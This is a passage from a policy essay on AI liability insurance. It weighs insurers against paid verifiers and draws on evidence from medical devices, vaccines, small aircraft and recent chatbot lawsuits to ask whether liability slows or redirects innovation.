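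An insurer's power to refuse cover could matter much more than the premium it charges. If the law required insurance, an AI company that was refused cover after failing an inspection could not keep operating by paying a little extra. Trout expects insurers to set conditions such as passing an inspection where they cannot price each company's risk accurately. The insurer would then act much like a licensing authority, and an AI company with a choice of insurers would look for the most lenient one.

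### Insurers compared with verifiers the developer pays

Many policymakers prefer independent verification organisations, which are licensed private certifiers like those Dean Ball proposed. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire them. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme for up to five of these organisations. Their certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it from liability.

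Weil objects that a developer would usually choose and pay its own verifier. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could take their securities to whichever agency would rate them highly. A government could revoke the licences of lax verifiers, but it would need the expertise to check their judgments, and governments' lack of that expertise is a main reason for using private verifiers. An insurer, by contrast, has to pay the claims if it misjudges a developer.

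Weil's opponents often cite Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products for their manufacturers and has a good reputation. Weil replies that fire insurers backed the laboratory when it began in 1894, and that the arrangement still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn, so they want an honest test. By the same reasoning, a verifier paid by the provider might do a reasonable job of preventing the $2 billion update, since the deployers who buy the model would lose money themselves. Weil's objection is much stronger for an AI system that attacks a stranger's computers.

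The main problem for Weil's alternative is that cyber insurers also had their own money at stake, and most still used questionnaires instead of inspections. Weil accepts that it is not enough for insurers to bear the risk. He would also make cover compulsory, require adequate capital and have the developer bear a share of the loss.

An insurer has even less reason to inspect carefully when accidents are rare. If a developer has a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster, an insurer that inspects it carelessly has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. For the largest catastrophes, Weil agrees that an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, because it could not cover the loss. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the dangers that premiums do not reflect.

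The two approaches could work together. CSIS wants licensed verifiers mainly because insurers cannot see how their customers control AI. Weil would let an insurer hire an outside firm to do the technical work, provided the firm answered to the insurer. So CSIS and Weil disagree mostly about who hires the verifier, and Weil thinks a modest amendment to the FRONTIER Act could settle it his way.

### Evidence that would favour each side

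Counting disasters will not soon show whether insurance makes AI companies more careful. If five providers each have a 1% chance a year of causing one, the industry should expect one every 20 years, or one every 40 if insurance halved the risk. Researchers could not detect that difference in time to act on it, so they would have to study smaller failures, as they did with unplanned shutdowns of nuclear reactors.

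Trout's view would gain support if insurers charged two providers of similar size very different premiums, and the one paying more went on to have more failures for the same amount of use. It would gain more support if insured companies then improved faster than similar uninsured companies, particularly where a new law had forced them to insure and no new safety rule took effect at the same time. Sceptics would also find it hard to dismiss a case in which an insurer made a provider postpone a release and the delay revealed a serious defect.

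Schwarcz and Wolff would look right if revenue and industry explained nearly all the variation in AI premiums, as they did in cyber insurance. Their case would be stronger if insured companies had as many failures as uninsured ones but lost fewer lawsuits over them.

Either test needs reliable incident data, which is one reason both sides support compulsory reporting. Even then, the comparison could mislead, because a company usually has to tell its insurer promptly about anything that might lead to a claim. Insured companies may therefore record more incidents even if they don't have more.

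## Whether liability slows innovation or redirects it

A provider can reduce its liability by making a model safer or by not releasing it. Supporters of limits on liability worry that it will keep useful products from being released. In 1990 the business scholar Michael Porter called American product liability "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation". Economists have since found cases, mostly in medicine, in which liability slowed innovation and others in which it encouraged it.

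### How liability changes what companies develop

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, give a simple model of the choice. A company sells an old product and is deciding how much research to do on a new one. Each product earns a profit of b before legal costs and has a probability r of injuring someone. An injury costs the company H on average, so its expected profit is b − rH. If research with a chance x of success costs x²/2, the company does best by choosing:

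x = (bₙ − bₒ) + (rₒ − rₙ)H

Here n marks the new product and o the old one. The term bₙ − bₒ is the extra profit from the new product. The term (rₒ − rₙ)H is the legal cost it avoids, which is negative if the new product is more dangerous. Suppose the new product would earn 0.2 more than the old one, which has a 20% injury risk. The company's chance of developing it is then:

| Cost of an injury to the company (H) | New product has a 10% injury risk | New product has a 40% injury risk |
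|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

Higher liability moves research from the dangerous product to the safe one. The effect is largest when the dangerous product is only slightly more profitable than the old one. If the dangerous product earned 0.8 more than the old one, instead of 0.2 more, the company would still have a 60% chance of developing it at the highest injury cost.

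Liability can also stop products that are worth having, because a company pays for the harm but keeps only part of the benefit. Suppose a medical model would produce $1 billion of benefits and $200 million of expected harm, and its developer would keep $100 million of the benefits. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would drop the model, even though society would be $800 million better off with it. In practice, companies may keep only a small part of the benefit. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value they created.

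Cutting liability is a crude way to close this gap because it saves the most money for the makers of the most dangerous products. Patents and research subsidies can reward the benefits of innovation without reducing what makers pay for the harm they cause.

### What insurance changes for small and large companies

Insurance does not reduce the average cost of harm, so a fair premium, which equals that cost, would not make the medical model viable. A flat premium, which is the same whatever the risk, would also remove the financial reward for a safer design.

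Even full coverage doesn't protect the policyholder from some losses, such as employees' time and damage to its reputation. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016) cites a study of 40,916 insured doctors, who on average spend more than four years of a forty-year career with an unresolved malpractice claim.

The effect of liability also depends on the company's size. Suppose an AI tool makes $10 million a year in profit before liability and has a 1% chance each year of causing a $500 million accident. A provider with billions in revenue can cover the $5 million of expected annual harm and still make money. A judgment-proof start-up with $20 million of assets faces an expected cost of only $200,000, because it can't lose more than it has. It would launch the tool even if the accident were three times as likely and the expected harm, at $15 million, exceeded the profit.

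The same start-up has much more to fear from an ordinary lawsuit. A $15 million defence would take three quarters of its assets even if it won, but would be a minor expense for the large provider. Weil and colleagues argue that insurance lets companies too small to insure themselves take on uncertain AI projects, which seems right for losses of this size.

### Evidence that liability redirects research

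*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) found that liability costs raised manufacturers' research intensity by 15% at the sample average and lowered it only when those costs were very high. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which suggests that companies were redesigning products to avoid lawsuits. But the study compared large companies over a few years in the 1980s, and makers of complicated products may both do more research and attract more lawsuits.

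Malpractice reform offers a better test, because states changed their laws at different times. Many capped damages for pain and suffering. Galasso and Luo found that between 1985 and 2005 there were about 14% fewer patents on medical instruments where caps applied, which suggests that fear of lawsuits had not been holding inventors back. The drop was largest in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and there was no significant drop in dentistry or optics. The likely explanation is that the caps made doctors less afraid of lawsuits, so they bought fewer devices that prevent mistakes. The most heavily cited patents did not decline, so the loss to medicine was probably smaller than 14%.

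Deployers are in roughly the same position as the doctors. If their contracts leave them with the cost of a model's mistakes, they have a reason to pay for monitoring tools and more reliable models, provided they know about the risk.

A safety scare can redirect research without any change in the law. In October 2009, a Los Angeles medical centre disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal radiation dose during CT brain scans. According to *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019), patents on radiation safety then more than doubled relative to patents on other features of such machines. New companies entered the market, but the largest manufacturers also increased their share of the innovation. A lawsuit may have some of the same effect just by publicising an injury.

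### When suppliers and defendants hold back

The clearest case of liability slowing innovation is in medical implants, where lawsuits over a jaw implant led many suppliers of polymers and silicone to stop selling to implant makers of all kinds. DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars supplying material for the jaw implant to its manufacturer, Vitek. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont. DuPont won every case, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

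In *When does product liability risk chill innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2019) measured the effect on implants not involved in the litigation. After 1990, patents on them fell by 36% relative to patents on other medical devices. American companies cut back more than foreign ones, which had better access to foreign suppliers. The suppliers' own polymer research did not fall, because implants were such a small part of their business. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had not helped to design or make the implant, and patenting recovered gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any benefit from fewer failures.

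Galasso and Luo think AI could have the same problem, since its harms are hard to predict and many of the companies building on it are start-ups that might go bankrupt if sued. The provider would then be the only defendant worth suing. Unlike DuPont, a provider makes much of its money from the product in question and cannot easily leave the market. It is more likely to forbid uses that bring in little revenue, such as medical advice.

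Lawsuits against a product's own manufacturer seem to delay new products more than they prevent them. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. During mass litigation over a type of device, defendants became about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new one, though their patenting did not slow. The litigation averaged about seven years, and applications recovered around the second year after it ended.

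Devices introduced during or after the litigation also appeared safer, although the study had no data on how often doctors used them. One reason for the delay may be that plaintiffs can use a safer redesign to argue that the original was defective. A seven-year delay would be far more serious in AI, where it would span many generations of models.

### Childhood vaccines

In 1986, Congress largely replaced liability for childhood vaccines with a federal fund, paid for by a tax on each dose. Most injured people claim from the fund without having to prove carelessness. Lawsuits against three makers of the diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus vaccine had risen from 4 to 73 in the early 1980s. By 1986, only two companies still made that vaccine, and the polio vaccine and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had one maker each.

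*What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry* (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023) compared vaccines that the law covered with others between 1980 and 1995. Production of the covered vaccines rose, but production rose three to six times as much for vaccines that Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, began to pay for. Only the Medicare changes clearly increased the development of new vaccines.

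Finkelstein, in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, linked policies that raised vaccine use to a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new vaccines. The policies included the 1986 fund and Medicare coverage of flu vaccination, so this average across policies does not show how much liability protection contributed. An earlier draft, *Health Policy and Technological Change*, found no increase in early-stage research.

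Philipson, Sun and Goldman found in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* that prices fell after the vaccine law without any loss of safety. They suggest that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already required so much testing that lawsuits added little to safety. AI has no comparable regulator, so replacing liability for AI models would remove more of the existing pressure on companies to be careful.

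### Small aircraft

The 1994 law on small aircraft was narrower, barring lawsuits against manufacturers over planes and parts more than 18 years old. American shipments of small aircraft had fallen from 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994, and many people blamed liability. The economist W. Kip Viscusi wrote that insurance had come to cost manufacturers $100,000 per plane, and that victims sued in 90% of crashes even though pilot error caused 85% of them. Cessna stopped making small propeller planes in the 1980s and resumed after the law passed.

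Aircraft shipments reached 2,816 in 2000, according to *General Aviation* (2001), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO. That was three times the 1994 figure but reversed only about 11% of the decline since 1978. Experts GAO consulted rated the law the most important cause of the rebound. They also credited a strong economy and programs that sold shares in business jets, and they blamed the earlier slump partly on recessions and declining interest in flying. The average price of a piston aircraft rose 25% after inflation between 1994 and 1999.

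The manufacturers' trade association claimed that research investment rose 150% in the law's first five years, as Warwick reported in *FlightGlobal*. The association had an interest in calling the law a success, and there was no comparison group. The law is also a weak precedent for AI. The average small plane in service was about 27 years old, so manufacturers had been facing lawsuits over decades of past sales, whereas AI providers retire most models within a few years.

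### Whether uninsured AI use is in effect prohibited

CSIS argues that, for many and perhaps most businesses, an activity they cannot insure is "effectively prohibited". Its leading example is Iranian oil. In 2012 the United States and its allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying it, and exports plummeted. The comparison is weaker for a retailer that connects a chatbot to its website. Nearly all major oil terminals require tankers to have liability insurance before they dock, but nobody checks the retailer's policy first. The comparison works better for small AI vendors, which often need insurance to win contracts.

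Exclusions have not visibly reduced adoption so far. Roughly 45% of businesses using Ramp's cards paid for AI in autumn 2025, before the standard exclusions took effect, and Kharazian's figure for October 2026 was 56.8%. Ramp's customers are not typical of American business, though, and adoption might have grown faster without the exclusions. It may also be that few businesses have lost cover yet, and CSIS's warning of slower adoption concerns future renewals. No study appears to have compared businesses whose policies exclude AI with similar businesses whose policies do not.

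China could eventually provide some evidence. CSIS reports that the Chinese government has announced measures to make AI insurance cheaper and easier to get. But Beijing promotes AI in many other ways, so the effect of insurance would be hard to isolate.

The leading providers are a better counterexample, since they have kept releasing models without all the insurance they want. Anthropic's copyright settlement did not keep investors away when the company went public four months after a judge approved the deal. But Josephine Wolff, writing in Tufts Now, expects lawsuits and settlements to have "profound consequences for who develops AI systems and how". Those consequences may fall mainly on companies with less money.

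### Product changes after chatbot lawsuits

Several chatbot makers announced safety features soon after families or users sued them.

| Company | Legal action | Change | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Suit over a 14-year-old's suicide, October 2024 | Stricter limits for minors, a clearer notice that the chatbot is not a person, and an alert after an hour's use | News coverage |
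| OpenAI | Suit over Adam Raine's death, August 2025 | Parental controls, launched in September 2025 | Federal inquiry and a Senate hearing |
| Character.AI | Several more suits by September 2025 | No open-ended chat for under-18s, announced in October 2025 | Federal inquiry, a new California law and a Senate bill |
| xAI | First suits over sexual images, January 2026 | Limits on editing photographs of real people, the same month | Investigations in California and Britain |

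The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered but does not prove it. Character.AI announced its first set of changes on the day the mother sued, so it had almost certainly designed them earlier. It may have expected the suit or been responding to the boy's death eight months before. When it later stopped minors from chatting freely, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. Publicity alone might have produced some of these changes, as it did with CT scanners.

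OpenAI also acted much faster than the medical device companies, even though California lets plaintiffs in strict liability cases use a later redesign as evidence of a defect. A chatbot maker can change its product in days, and more people may sue if it waits.

It is unclear whether any of these features has prevented an injury. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors supports both sides of the debate, because it protects vulnerable teenagers but also takes a product away from others who were using it harmlessly.

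### Where pooling would help and where it would subsidise risk

Pooling would most help a company that has a useful product but could not survive an ordinary lawsuit. If the start-up with $20 million of assets had a 2% chance each year of needing a $15 million defence, a fair premium would be $300,000 a year. It could easily pay that out of $10 million in profit.

The implant suppliers' problem is harder to solve. DuPont could afford $40 million, but it had no reason to insure a line of business that earned a few thousand dollars, because almost any premium would have exceeded the revenue. The implant makers had much more to gain, so they would have had to insure their supplier. The AI equivalent might be a pool of medical deployers that also paid the provider's legal costs, which would give the provider less reason to forbid medical uses.

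Pooling would probably not change which models the richest providers build, since they can already pay ordinary claims. It could do more for shared research into preventing failures. The vaccine studies suggest that paying customers can encourage development more than relief from lawsuits does. A mutual that required its members to use a proven monitoring tool would give the tool's inventors paying customers.

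A pool subsidises risk when members pay the same whatever they build. In Galasso and Luo's model, this is like setting the cost of an injury to zero, which makes the dangerous product as attractive as the safe one. Suppose a provider has an AI model that would earn $50 million a year and cause $80 million of expected harm. If the provider had to pay for all the harm itself, releasing the model would lose it $30 million, so it would keep the model off the market. In a pool of five that shares all losses equally, it would pay $16 million of the harm and keep $34 million, while its rivals paid the other $64 million. The release could still benefit the public if the model were worth more than $30 million a year to other people, but the provider would release it either way.

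The vaccine fund at first avoided some of this problem by taxing riskier products more. From 1988 to 1992, the tax was $4.56 on a dose of the vaccine that included pertussis, the component behind most of the lawsuits, and 6 cents on the children's version without it, according to Kim and colleagues. An AI pool would similarly need to charge riskier members higher premiums, but with much less evidence for setting them.

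Immunity from lawsuits can encourage risk too. In 2008 the Supreme Court protected medical devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review from many state claims. Approvals then rose in high-risk categories relative to low-risk ones, according to *Responses to Liability Immunization* (2020). Some of those devices may have been valuable treatments that fear of lawsuits had delayed, and the FDA had reviewed each one. A pool with flat premiums would encourage risky AI models in much the same way, but without a comparable review unless the pool's own inspectors could refuse cover.
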